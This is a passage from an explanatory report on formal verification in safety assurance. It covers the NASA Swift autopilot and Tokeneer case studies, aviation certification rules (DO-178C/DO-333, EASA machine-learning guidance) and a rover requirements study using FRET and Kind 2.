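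One axiom is weaker still, stating that the negative of any desired change of heading is also a desired change of heading. The program sometimes has to reverse the sign, but the axiom has no condition on when, so the provers could also accept code that turned the aircraft the wrong way. Denney and colleagues describe their axioms and patterns as preliminary and not yet validated. They suggest that people inspect the axioms or test them against an executable model that has itself been inspected.

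The 20 assumptions need evidence from outside the software. For example, `m_heading_rad` holds the current heading only if the magnetometer is accurate, and iron in the aircraft disturbs it. The team therefore rotates the aircraft before each flight to calibrate the heading, and its procedure manuals describe how. The proof about the source code depends on someone having done this calibration.

The controller's settings rest on other evidence. Engineers derived some of them from a theory that treats sideways and up-and-down motion separately, which works only while the angles stay small. Part of the evidence that this was acceptable for the Swift was that the pilots had never noticed any behaviour that contradicted the theory. Denney and colleagues want the case to show where it relies on such expert judgement, because engineers rarely write these decisions down. They call the evidence "non-formal"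 because "informal" would suggest lower standards, and much of it comes from careful engineering and mathematics.

AUTOCERT also assumes that the program's library functions meet their specifications, without checking their code. The generated argument has a separate branch for each library function, which records that someone inspected or tested the function and where to find the report.

Denney and Pai ask why anyone should trust the verifier's output. In *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, Basir, Denney and Fischer address the same problem for code written by other programs. They argue that using a black-box verifier only moves the trust from the code generator to the verifier. A generated argument helps because a reviewer can follow its steps. For the Swift, Denney and colleagues checked by hand that every line number and dependency in the argument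 was correct.

However, the argument is still a product of the tool it describes. If a bug made AUTOCERT skip a verification condition, the goal for that condition would also be missing from the diagram, so an auditor would see no diamond. Denney and Pai acknowledge that they have not yet dealt with the argument about the tool. Until somebody does, the trusted base includes the provers, AUTOCERT and the software that draws the diagram. Checking a generated argument by hand is practical for 51 lines but would not be for a whole autopilot.

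### Tokeneer inside a proof assistant

Tokeneer is a station that controls the door to a secure area. A visitor presents a card with three certificates containing the visitor's identity, clearance and fingerprint template. The station checks the certificates against each other, reads a fingerprint if it needs one, and unlocks the door when the visitor removes the card. In the original assurance work, Praxis High Integrity Systems and SPRE Inc. wrote a formal specification and used it to argue that the station meets six security requirements. The station passed an independent assessment at level 5 of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, and researchers still use it as a benchmark.

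In *Integration of formal proof into unified assurance cases with Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2021) rebuilt part of this work in the proof assistant Isabelle. SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is a standard format for assurance cases that covers GSN and similar notations. An Isabelle file can contain ordinary text as well as definitions and proofs, and the text can contain references that Isabelle checks. Isabelle/SACM adds commands for creating the parts of an assurance case.

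The author writes each claim in ordinary language and can put references to theorems or definitions within it. Each claim has a status, such as asserted, assumed, in need of support, or defeated. An inference connects claims to other claims, and an evidence link connects a claim to an artefact, which can be a specification, a document or a verification result. Further commands record who produced the artefact, when, and by what technique. In one example, a verification result refers to a theorem in the same file, the proof method that established it, and the engineer in charge, "Anne Other".

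Isabelle checks these references while the author is typing. It reports an error if a reference points to something that does not exist or has the wrong type, such as an artefact where a claim should be. If a change to the model breaks the proof of a theorem, Isabelle cannot process the evidence that refers to the theorem, or anything that refers to that evidence, so the author finds out at once which claims have lost their support. In the Swift case, someone has to run AUTOCERT again and regenerate the argument to find this out.

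Isabelle does not check whether one claim follows from another. Foster and colleagues kept the claims outside Isabelle's logic so that authors could use informal reasoning and explanation. An author could support "The door is secure" with "The manual is in English", and Isabelle would accept the inference because both claims exist. It also cannot check whether a document contains what the author says it does. Putting the whole case into a proof assistant makes it much easier to keep organized, but people still have to judge most of the argument.

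Foster and colleagues modelled the station with 60 state variables and 38 main operations, and stated 30 invariants, conditions that must be true before and after every operation. To prove that an operation preserves an invariant, Isabelle calculates the weakest condition that must hold beforehand for the invariant to hold afterwards. If the operation sets *x* to *y* + 1 and the invariant is *x* > 0, that condition is *y* + 1 > 0. Isabelle then has to prove that the condition follows from what was true before the operation. The model produced several hundred such proof tasks.

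Foster and colleagues proved three of the six security requirements, which the original project had argued only semi-formally:

- If the latch is unlocked, the station holds a card with the right certificates, with a matching fingerprint where needed, or a guard's card.
- An alarm goes off whenever the door or latch is insecure.
- The configuration changes only while an administrator is logged on.

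The proof attempt uncovered gaps in the original specification, which experts had written and independent assessors had accepted. Completing the verification required adding a few missing invariants.

Foster and colleagues left out two requirements about audit records because the original project had never formalised them. They also left out one about permitted entry times, for technical reasons. A claim that Tokeneer meets all six requirements therefore needs other evidence for these three.

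The three theorems also cover only the specification, not the door or the program that runs in the station. The original specification was in Z, a mathematical notation. Foster and colleagues rewrote its operations in a form closer to a program because Isabelle can calculate with that form more easily. They kept the names and structure, so a reviewer can compare the two versions. The latch in the model is only a variable with two values, locked and unlocked, so someone still has to test whether the real bolt moves when the variable changes.

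The York group also applied Isabelle/SACM to an autonomous underwater vehicle, together with the company D-RisQ, in *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi, O'Halloran and colleagues, 2020). Tokeneer deals mostly with certificates and permissions, but a vehicle's requirements involve speeds and distances, so the group encoded the SI system of units in Isabelle. When units are part of the logic, a proof assistant can reject a formula that compares a distance with a speed. In the Swift's autopilot, by contrast, the only sign that a variable is in feet or radians is the end of its name, such as `_ft` or `_rad`.

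A team that already uses another verifier will probably find the NASA approach easier to adopt. Denney and Pai expect it to work for other kinds of formal tool, and they had a preliminary connection to IKOS, a static analyser. A team that chooses Isabelle/SACM gets continuous checking, but needs people who can use Isabelle. Foster and colleagues hope to make Isabelle easier to use by running it behind a graphical editor, so that engineers can keep drawing GSN diagrams.

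### Whether to formalise the argument

Neither group proves the steps of the argument that connect ordinary claims. John Rushby of the research institute SRI International argues for going further in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013). He separates two kinds of doubt about a safety case. People may know too little about the system and its surroundings, or they may reason badly from what they know. Only human experience can reduce doubts about knowledge, but a machine can in principle check the reasoning. Reviewers could then spend their time checking whether the premises are true.

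The car from the opening example shows how this would work. Let *d* be the true distance, *m* the measured distance and *B* the statement that the car brakes. The camera claim becomes |*m* − *d*| ≤ 1. With the mistaken threshold of 10 m, the controller's claim is *m* ≤ 10 ⇒ *B*. The goal above them is *d* ≤ 10 ⇒ *B*. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, can search for a case where the two lower claims are true and the upper one is false. It might return *d* = 9.8 and *m* = 10.6, with the brake off. With a threshold of 11 m, no such case exists. A tired reviewer could easily miss this mistake, but the solver finds it in a fraction of a second. In Isabelle/SACM, the author could get the same check by stating the step as a theorem and citing it as evidence, but nothing requires this.

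Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher at NASA, objected to this programme in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015). He surveyed the literature and argued that it was unclear whether formalisation improves assurance arguments at all, or enough to be worth doing. It might even do harm, because fewer people can read formal logic than a GSN diagram. He called for experiments to settle the question. His objection is to formalising the argument that connects the claims, so someone who agrees with him can still want proofs about programs.

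The York group accepts part of this. In an earlier paper on Isabelle/SACM, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues propose machine-checked logic as a remedy for faulty arguments, but add that assurance cases are mainly for people to read and that formal models need informal validation. This is a good reason to leave the claims in ordinary language, but it also means that Isabelle/SACM cannot provide much evidence for Rushby's side. The missing invariants in Tokeneer show that formalising a specification can expose gaps, but nobody found them by formalising the argument.

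The Swift study does not answer this question either. Denney and colleagues proposed measuring how understandable their case was by asking readers to rate each element on a five-point scale, but they reported no ratings. They expected people with different expertise to disagree.

Evidence about formal methods in general is also mixed. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) cites studies in which formal methods were very effective at finding errors, but notes that their design caused some controversy. In surveys, many practitioners called the methods promising but hard to learn, expensive and difficult to maintain. The paper also cites the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that a proof convinces people by how it is organised, however formal it is.

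Graydon is right that the evidence is thin, and an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant mistakes in an assurance case, give one group of reviewers the ordinary version and another group a version with solver checks, and compare how many mistakes each group found and how long it took. They should include mistakes that no solver can find, such as the missing speed limit in the car's contract, because reviewers may look less carefully for those when they see that the logic has passed a solver's checks.

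In the meantime, it makes sense to formalise the steps that a calculation can settle, such as composing two contracts, where the arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Formalising the claim that a team has identified all the hazards is much less useful. Someone could write the claim as a formula, but a prover could derive it only by assuming that the list of hazards is complete.

### Language models and the cost of formalising

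Graydon objected partly to the cost, which language models may reduce. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) describes an early attempt, a desktop program in which a language model suggests how to split a goal into sub-goals and then translates each goal into a formula. The user can correct both the split and the formulas. Z3 and other solvers check whether the sub-goals imply the goal above them, and if they do not, the program uses the solver's counterexample to explain the error. This is essentially the check in the car example, with a language model writing the formulas.

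Chen and colleagues first simplify the GSN diagram. They keep the goals and evidence, and turn the strategies, context and assumptions into descriptions attached to them. This is risky because the solver ignores the descriptions. The assumption that visibility is at least 50 m would become text beside a formula, and unless someone also wrote it into the formula, the camera claim would seem to hold in fog.

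Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2, and found that the generated cases were 50–80% similar to human-written ones. Similarity is weak evidence of correctness, since a single wrong digit can make a case invalid. They also report that, in several industrial case studies, Trusta quickly found subtle problems that people typically miss when inspecting a case by hand. This finding is more relevant to Graydon's question, although case studies by a tool's developers are weaker evidence than the experiments he wanted.

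Language models have improved a lot since then, and researchers have also tried them as reviewers. Yu and colleagues (2025) wrote common review criteria as logical rules and asked language models to judge assurance cases against those rules. Several models did fairly well, but the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

By 2026, AI agents could write millions of lines of proof for Signal's encryption library, so the work of writing formulas and proofs is no longer a strong objection to formalising an argument. Graydon's concern about readers remains, because somebody who understands both the system and the notation has to compare every formula an agent writes with the original sentence. In an assurance case, many of those sentences come from flight procedures, sensor datasheets and pilots' experience, and the people who understand them best often cannot read the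 formulas.

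## Aviation certification rules: when a proof may replace a test

In the Swift and Tokeneer studies, each team decided for itself how much a proof should count. A company that wants to put software on an airliner must instead convince a certification authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The authorities rely on shared standards that list objectives the company must meet. The company earns certification credit for a proof or a test report when an authority accepts it as meeting an objective.

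Companies have had a recognised way to earn certification credit for proofs about ordinary software since the early 2010s, but in 2026 they still had to negotiate much of the credit for proofs about neural networks case by case.

### What DO-178C and DO-333 allow

DO-178C is the standard for airborne software. The American body RTCA issued it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. Engineers assign the software a level from A to E according to what its failure could do to the aircraft. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D, where the effects would be minor. Most of these objectives concern verification.

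DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, treated formal methods as an "alternate method". HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explains that applicants had to persuade the authority to give credit for them, and that many objectives referred explicitly to tests. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, removed the need to justify formal methods as an alternative, as NASA's Langley research centre points out.

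Under DO-333, a proof can show that detailed requirements follow from more general ones, or that source code meets its requirements. Companies otherwise check this mostly through reviews. Under several conditions, a proof can also replace many tests of the compiled program against its requirements.

The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it does not, though it may raise false alarms. A bug search that finds none does not qualify, because it may have missed some. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the company must write down and justify every assumption in the analysis. If the proof is about source code and the company wants credit for the compiled program, it must also show that the compiler preserved the proved property.

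The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains where these conditions appear in DO-333. The forum is a user group, and its paper is not official guidance. Asked by someone in industry why the supplement added no objectives to the table for the compiled program, the forum answered that those objectives are the same whether a company tests the program or proves it correct. The additional work appears in the next table, which covers checks on the verification itself. One objective there, FM-10, requires the company to show that its formal method is well defined, justified and suitable.

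The same table deals with structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised. If tests based on the requirements never reach some code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. A proof does not run the program, so it has no coverage to measure. The company must instead show that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that there are no unintended dependencies between data, and that there is no unnecessary code. According to Military Embedded Systems, developers who replace unit tests with proofs in SPARK can meet these objectives through formal verification and reviews, as Airbus and Dassault Aviation have done.

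Completeness is the hardest of these to show. IronFleet's specification left out repeated requests, so tests based on it would probably never have sent a request twice. A coverage report would then have shown that no test ran the code for handling repeats, and someone would have asked why that code was there.

### Qualifying the prover

If a tool replaces a verification step and nobody checks its output, the company must qualify the tool. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how. The company states what the tool has to do in this project, tests it against that statement and keeps records of the exact version. Qualification has five levels of rigour, and the strictest applies to tools that could put an error into level A software, such as code generators. A prover can only fail to detect an error, so it usually needs one of the two lowest levels.

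Formal tools have rarely been qualified, according to NASA Langley, so it paid contractors to simulate the process for three of them. Two were model checkers, Java PathFinder and Kind 2, and the third was CodeHawk, which analyses programs by abstract interpretation. Even a modest set of qualification tests can be valuable. For example, one test with a deliberately false program would have exposed IronFleet's faulty prover installation. If the prover produces certificates, the company can qualify the certificate checker instead of the prover.

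### One requirement and its records

Suppose an autopilot must never command a roll steeper than 30°, or 15° when the aircraft flies slower than 150 knots. A function takes the requested roll and the airspeed, chooses the limit, and reduces any request that exceeds it. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years, but a prover can cover them in one analysis.

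The proof might fail at first. Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. If the requested roll is NaN, the checks against the upper and lower limits are both false, so the function passes the value on unchanged. The prover reports this as a counterexample. The engineers can add a requirement for such inputs, or they can assume that the calling function never sends one and provide evidence for that assumption, perhaps another proof.

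A NaN in the airspeed is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. The NaN makes the condition "airspeed below 150" false, so the formal requirement permits 30° of roll even though the aircraft may be flying at 120 knots. Only a reviewer who asks what happens when the airspeed sensor fails will notice this.

The finished file for this requirement would contain records like these:

| What the company has to show | Record |
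|---|---|
| The limits of 30° and 15° are right | Flight analysis and minutes of a requirements review |
| The detailed requirement implies the general one | Proof |
| The source code meets the detailed requirement for all permitted inputs | Proof and the prover's qualification record |
| Both inputs are ordinary numbers, and the airspeed is in knots | Proof about the calling function and review of the sensor's interface document |
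| The compiler preserved the proved property | Analysis of the compiled code |
| The program works on the aircraft's computer | Tests on that computer |
| No requirement is missing and no code is unnecessary | Analysis of data dependencies and a review |

DO-178C also requires two-way trace links between requirements, code, tests and results. If the company later changes its compiler, it can use the links to find the evidence that the change affects, namely the analysis of the compiled code and the tests on the aircraft's computer. The proofs about the source code remain valid.

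The tests on that computer are still needed because the source code doesn't determine everything that happens there. An interrupt may arrive at a bad moment, another program may overwrite a variable, or the sensor may send its bytes in the opposite order from what the software expects. A proof about the compiled program covers more, but it still relies on a model of the processor, as the Signal proof did. Collins Aerospace (2019), an avionics manufacturer, said formal methods could eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

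Formal analysis can settle some questions about how a program runs on the computer. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013) report that Airbus uses it to calculate a program's longest possible running time and maximum stack memory use. They also describe formal verification at Airbus and Dassault as a cost-effective alternative to testing. Several of them worked for those companies or for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, so the cost claim needs independent support.

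NASA Langley's *DO-333 Case Studies* came from a study that started in 2012 because NASA expected companies to need more guidance than the supplement gave. *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) presents three examples, each using a different class of formal method to meet DO-178C objectives.

### Why the rules do not fit a neural network

An auditor can point to the line of code in the roll limiter that compares the airspeed with 150. A trained network has no such line, and its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody chose individually. Cofer (2023) argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that neither these weights nor the lines of code that process them represent design choices traceable to a requirement.

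Structural coverage also fails for neural networks, because their code mostly multiplies and adds, and runs in much the same way for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The measure therefore no longer helps to find unintended behaviour.

EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the learning process. The developer must show that the data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, measure performance on independent data, and give a quantified bound on how well the network generalises to new inputs. The developer must also show that the model's behaviour has not degraded in conversion to the version that runs on the aircraft, a condition similar to the one DO-333 sets for compilers.

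### ForMuLA: proofs about a bearing monitor

EASA and Collins Aerospace ran a joint project, ForMuLA, to study what formal methods could contribute to learning assurance, and reported on it in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the project's example system, a deep neural network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not directly affect the flight controls.

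The project used formal methods to examine stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. One of the intended behaviours was monotonicity, which for a bearing means roughly that signs of faster wear should not lead to a longer estimate. Robustness means that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. If *f* is the network and *x* is a recorded input, a robustness property has the form

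|*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ ε for every *x′* within δ of *x*.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) describes how a Collins team checked such properties on an estimator of this kind. The team wanted properties that held for all inputs, but replaced them with local properties around the points of the test data set. It used abstract interpretation, which calculates a range certain to contain every possible output. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds.

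The range can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons always produce the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a simple analysis that treats the two neurons as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so a large network may fail the check even though its real outputs satisfy the property. Kirov and colleagues therefore added a second step, which uses simulation to look for an input that violates the property. Finding one shows that the property is false, but if the simulation finds none, the question remains open for that point.

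A successful proof covers many inputs that no one tested, but only near the recorded ones. Collins also supplied its estimator as a problem for an annual contest between verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes robustness problems in which 2 to 16 inputs change by 5–40%. The network has many more inputs, and the others presumably keep their recorded values. If so, the proved regions have no volume in the full input space, because they exclude any change to those other inputs. An auditor who reads "robustness proved" should ask how many inputs were allowed to vary, and around which points.

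Whether the test points represent real bearings is a statistical question. Kirov and colleagues replaced global properties with local ones, but left testing this replacement and calculating the error it introduces to later work. The ForMuLA team used statistical methods to assess data quality. The accuracy of the estimates also has to be measured with data, because no formula gives a bearing's true remaining life for a prover to compare with the network's output.

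EASA names scalability as the main difficulty and says the tools need further development, especially for models with many inputs. The organisers of VNN-COMP, a contest for neural network verification tools, still used the bearing problem in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists three versions of the network, with different numbers of filters and input sizes, so that researchers can see how their tools perform as the problem grows.

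The ForMuLA report describes opportunities "from a theoretical perspective". It recommends no particular method or tool and does not establish a rule that gives certification credit for a proof. Much of the published evidence comes from Collins, which would benefit if regulators accepted its methods.

### Smaller networks

Formal analysis has found faults in neural networks for aircraft. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verification tool Marabou. The network always turned away, as intended, when another aircraft was flying in the same direction and closer than 2,750 m, but it did not turn away when the other aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance. Test flights could easily have missed that case.

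Cofer suggests starting with networks whose failure would matter little or whose inputs are few and simple. At level D, a company could treat the network as a black box and test it. For a network with a few numerical inputs, he thinks even level A may be possible if the company can show by proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing that the network has no unintended behaviour. Networks that interpret camera images, such as TaxiNet, which helps an aircraft steer while taxiing, have far more inputs and much vaguer requirements.

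Collins has since developed a method for the simpler networks and presents it in a talk hosted by MathWorks. The method divides the whole input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each region, dividing the space more finely where necessary. Unlike the bearing analysis, this leaves no gaps between test points. But the computation required rises quickly with the number of inputs. With ten intervals per input, a network with four inputs has 10,000 regions, and one with 20 inputs has 10²⁰. The method also needs a known function to compare the network with, so it suits networks that replace a slow calculation but not the bearing monitor.

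### European and American rules in 2026

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance for early applicants. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance, alongside runtime monitors and automatically generated tests. For now, EASA accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B.

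The concept paper replaces traceability from requirement to code with traceability of the data and the training. A developer must be able to reconstruct how each version of a model was produced, from the raw data through the training runs to the final weights. If some bearing measurements turn out to be wrong, the developer can use this traceability to find which versions were trained on them, but not to explain why a particular weight has its value.

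The binding rules are still in preparation, so a company cannot treat the proposals as final. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to meet them, and EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the public had three months to comment and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

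The industry standard has also taken longer than planned. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International has been working on it since 2019 as ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of Draft 7, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. DATE's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 keynote abstract, still describes the standard as under development. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that only the final published version will be official.

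Draft 7 covers models up to level C that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that nobody can trace the low-level design of such a model directly to what the system needs to do. The draft therefore treats the model and its data processing as one "machine learning constituent" and sets requirements for its performance and data. Once developers implement the constituent in software and hardware, the existing standards apply again. In the DATE abstract, the speaker expects formal methods to play a large role in safety assurance but does not promise certification credit for them.

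According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic objection to the draft, which is that it puts too much emphasis on the development process, when the FAA wants evidence about the finished model. The FAA has listed characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements, including the expected error, the completeness of the data, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A robustness proof would be direct evidence for the last of these, but the expected error is a statistical quantity and has to be estimated from data.

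The FAA has agreed on evidence for one small neural network, which Collins built to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could learn at low risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a file containing the network's design and operating conditions, the origin of its training data, and test results. The FAA recorded its agreement in an issue paper, which sets out how a particular project may comply with the rules. EASA can make similar arrangements through special conditions. A company that wants credit for a proof about a neural network must therefore persuade the authority to accept it in each project, much as companies had to for all formal methods under DO-178B.

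## The inspection rover study: splitting a system requirement into component contracts

A robot's battery logic, route planner and camera may each suit a different verification tool, so the robot's assurance case has to combine results that no single tool can check together. Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues (2021) tried this on a small autonomous rover in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*. The team, from NASA's Ames Research Center and universities in Britain and Ireland, combined the results in AdvoCATE, Ames's assurance-case editor. The rover is a research design, and nobody implemented the full system.

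The rover explores a square indoor grid of known size and inspects cells that are hotter than expected. A vision component detects obstacles and an infrared component finds the hot cells. A goal reasoning agent, a small decision-making program, picks the hottest unvisited cell as the next goal unless the rover has to recharge. A planner computes routes around the obstacles, and a second small program picks the shortest. An interface turns the chosen route into movements, and a battery monitor reports the remaining charge.

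### From a hazard to a requirement

The team's safety expert asked how each component could fail and what would follow, and recorded 25 hazards in AdvoCATE. The two most general were losing the rover and finishing the inspection before visiting every hot cell. Causes of losing the rover include running out of battery and hitting an obstacle. For each hazard, AdvoCATE drew a bow tie diagram, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and protective measures in between.

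The team planned three measures to keep the rover's battery from running out. They would formally analyse the navigation system and the battery controller. They would fix the charging station's position in advance, so that the rover could always estimate whether it had enough charge to get back. If the rover used more charge than expected, it would abandon its goal and return to the station.

From the hazards, the team derived three system requirements:

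- R1: The battery must never run out.
- R2: The rover must never hit an obstacle.
- R3: The rover must visit every hot cell that is reachable.

It then split these into requirements on individual components, which brought the total to 28.

The protective measures also changed the design. The planner now computes two routes, one from the current position to the goal and one from the goal to the charging station. The interface sets a recharge flag if the remaining charge is less than the two routes need together. The team also added a map validator, which checks that the starting cell, the charging station, the obstacles and the hot cells are all in different places.

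### Three forms of the battery requirement

The team wrote all 28 requirements in FRETISH, the restricted English used by NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Each sentence contains a component, the word "shall" and a response, in that order, and can also include a condition, a timing and a mode of operation. FRET displays the sentence's meaning in words and a diagram, and translates it into a formula in temporal logic, which has operators for time. Another tool turns the formula into a contract in Lustre, a programming language in which every variable has a value at each tick of a clock.

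The table shows R1 and one of its component requirements, R1.2, in each of these forms. H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and FTP is true only at the first step. GRA stands for the goal reasoning agent.

| Form | R1 | R1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | The rover shall not run out of battery | The charging station is the next goal whenever the recharge flag is true |
| FRETISH | `Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0` | `if recharge GRA shall immediately satisfy goal = chargePosition` |
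| Temporal logic | `H(battery > 0)` | `H((recharge and (Y(not recharge) or FTP)) => goal = chargePosition)` |
| Lustre contract | Guarantee | Assumption |

Translating R1.2 into FRETISH weakened it. The English requirement uses "whenever", but in FRETISH "if recharge" applies only at the moment when the flag changes from false to true. If the flag stays true for three steps, the formula covers only the first, so an agent could set off for the charging station and then turn aside to a hot cell. The team's agent does more than the formula requires, because it selects the station at every step while the flag is true. A replacement agent could satisfy the formula and still strand the rover. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025), which looks back on the rover and three later projects, reports that FRET has since gained a condition that applies continuously.

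The last row of the table also needs a check. The tool that generates the contracts writes a requirement as an assumption if it refers only to a model's inputs, as R1.2 does. But the goal reasoning agent has to deliver R1.2, so its own contract must list R1.2 as a guarantee. For every assumption, an auditor should check that another component's contract guarantees it, because otherwise nobody has to prove it. The paper also labels the Lustre line for R1 as "R1.2". This is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in the real files would trace the battery guarantee to the wrong requirement.

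Seven requirements needed first-order logic, which can make statements about every cell of a grid. FRET could not express this, and according to Farrell and colleagues it still could not in 2025. The team used placeholder variables and replaced them with proper quantifiers in Lustre, partly by hand. One of the seven, R3.3, is that the goal shall be the hottest unvisited cell when the recharge flag is false. Its formal version is

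not recharge ⇒ for every cell *i*: not visited[*i*] ⇒ heat[goal] ≥ heat[*i*].

The formula compares the goal with every unvisited cell but does not require the goal to be unvisited. A rover that stayed at the hottest cell would satisfy the formula forever. Another requirement has to rule this out, and a reviewer who reads only the English sentence would not notice that one is needed.

### Proving R1 from contracts

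The team drew the rover's architecture in Simulink, a program for designing and simulating systems as block diagrams. CoCoSim, an open-source tool, translates the diagram into Lustre and attaches the contracts to the blocks. The model checker Kind 2 then checks whether the component contracts together imply the system's contract, which it can do even if the blocks are empty. It also checks whether an implemented component satisfies its own contract.

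For R1, the first job took less than 20 seconds because Kind 2 had to analyze only the interface and the battery monitor. The rover accepts a goal only if it will have enough charge left there to reach the charging station. Suppose that crossing a cell uses one unit of charge and the rover has 12 units. The next hot cell is 5 cells away, and the charging station is 6 cells from there. Both legs together use 11 units, so the rover goes to the hot cell and arrives with 7. The next hot cell would take 3 units, plus 5 to reach the station. Since 8 is more than 7, the interface sets the recharge flag, and the rover drives to the station and arrives with 1 unit.

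The comparison has to be strict. If the rover accepted the first trip with exactly 11 units and then had to recharge, it would reach the station with 0, but R1 requires more than 0. Model checkers are good at finding such boundary cases.

Kind 2 cannot check the rover's battery consumption per cell. If a rough floor raised it to 1.2 units, the rover would arrive at the first hot cell with 6 units and need 7.2 to reach the station. R1 would then be false even though the proof was correct. The plan to abandon the goal when consumption is too high helps only if the rover detects the high consumption early enough, so the assurance case needs measurements of consumption on real floors and with an old battery.

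### Circular reasoning between the planner and the battery interface

The interface calculates the recharge flag from the planned routes, and the reasoning agent uses the flag to choose the next goal, which determines the next routes. If each component's contract assumes that the other component works correctly, a proof about the pair may be circular.

Suppose one contract guarantees that *x* is 1 if *y* is 1, and another guarantees that *y* is 1 if *x* is 1. Each contract guarantees what the other assumes, but together they do not prove that both variables are 1, because *x* = *y* = 0 also satisfies them. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that such mutual dependence is a known source of unsound proofs.

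The conclusion becomes valid if each guarantee depends only on earlier steps. Let the first contract require *x* to be 1 at step *n* if *y* was 1 at every step before *n*, and let the second require the same with *x* and *y* swapped. Step 0 has no earlier steps, so both variables must be 1 there. If both have been 1 up to step *n* − 1, both must be 1 at step *n*. By induction, both are always 1.

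*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows where this reasoning stops working. In its example, one program repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and another repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0. The first program guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both variables at 0, because neither program can be the first to violate its guarantee. The same programs also satisfy a second pair of contracts, in which *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* eventually becomes 1, and the reverse. Yet both variables stay at 0 forever. The argument that neither program can fail first doesn't apply to the second pair, because a failure to do something "eventually" doesn't happen at any particular moment.

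The simple contract A ⇒ G over a complete behaviour is not enough for this argument, even with "always". If both variables changed to 1 at the same moment, both assumptions would be false, so neither program would have broken its contract. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. Under this rule, a component's guarantee may fail only after its assumption has failed.

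In the rover, the reasoning agent has to react to the flag in the same step, because R1.2 contains the word "immediately". The delay must therefore come elsewhere in the loop, and one delay is enough. The interface could calculate the flag from the previous step's routes, which Lustre can refer to with its `pre` operator. Each step would then use the old routes to produce a new flag, then a new goal, then new routes. Bourbouh and colleagues describe how the flag goes back to the agent, which then generates the next plan, but they don't discuss whether all the contracts in the loop meet the condition for sound induction. They assume that the navigation system and the interface run at about the same rate. If the interface on a real rover ran ten times as often as the planner, its flag could refer to an old route, and somebody would have to repeat the proof with a model of the two clocks.

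R1 suits induction because a battery runs out at a definite moment. R3, that the rover shall visit all reachable heat points, concerns what eventually happens. The usual way to prove such a requirement is to find a number that keeps decreasing, here the number of hot cells still to visit. But this number could stop decreasing while R1 remained true. Suppose the hottest unvisited cell is too far away for a round trip even on a full battery. The interface keeps the recharge flag set, the agent keeps choosing the charging station, and the fully charged rover stays there and never visits the cooler cells either. "Reachable" in R3 therefore has to take the battery into account, and the agent has to skip cells that are not reachable in this sense.

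### Where Kind 2 stopped and what Event-B added

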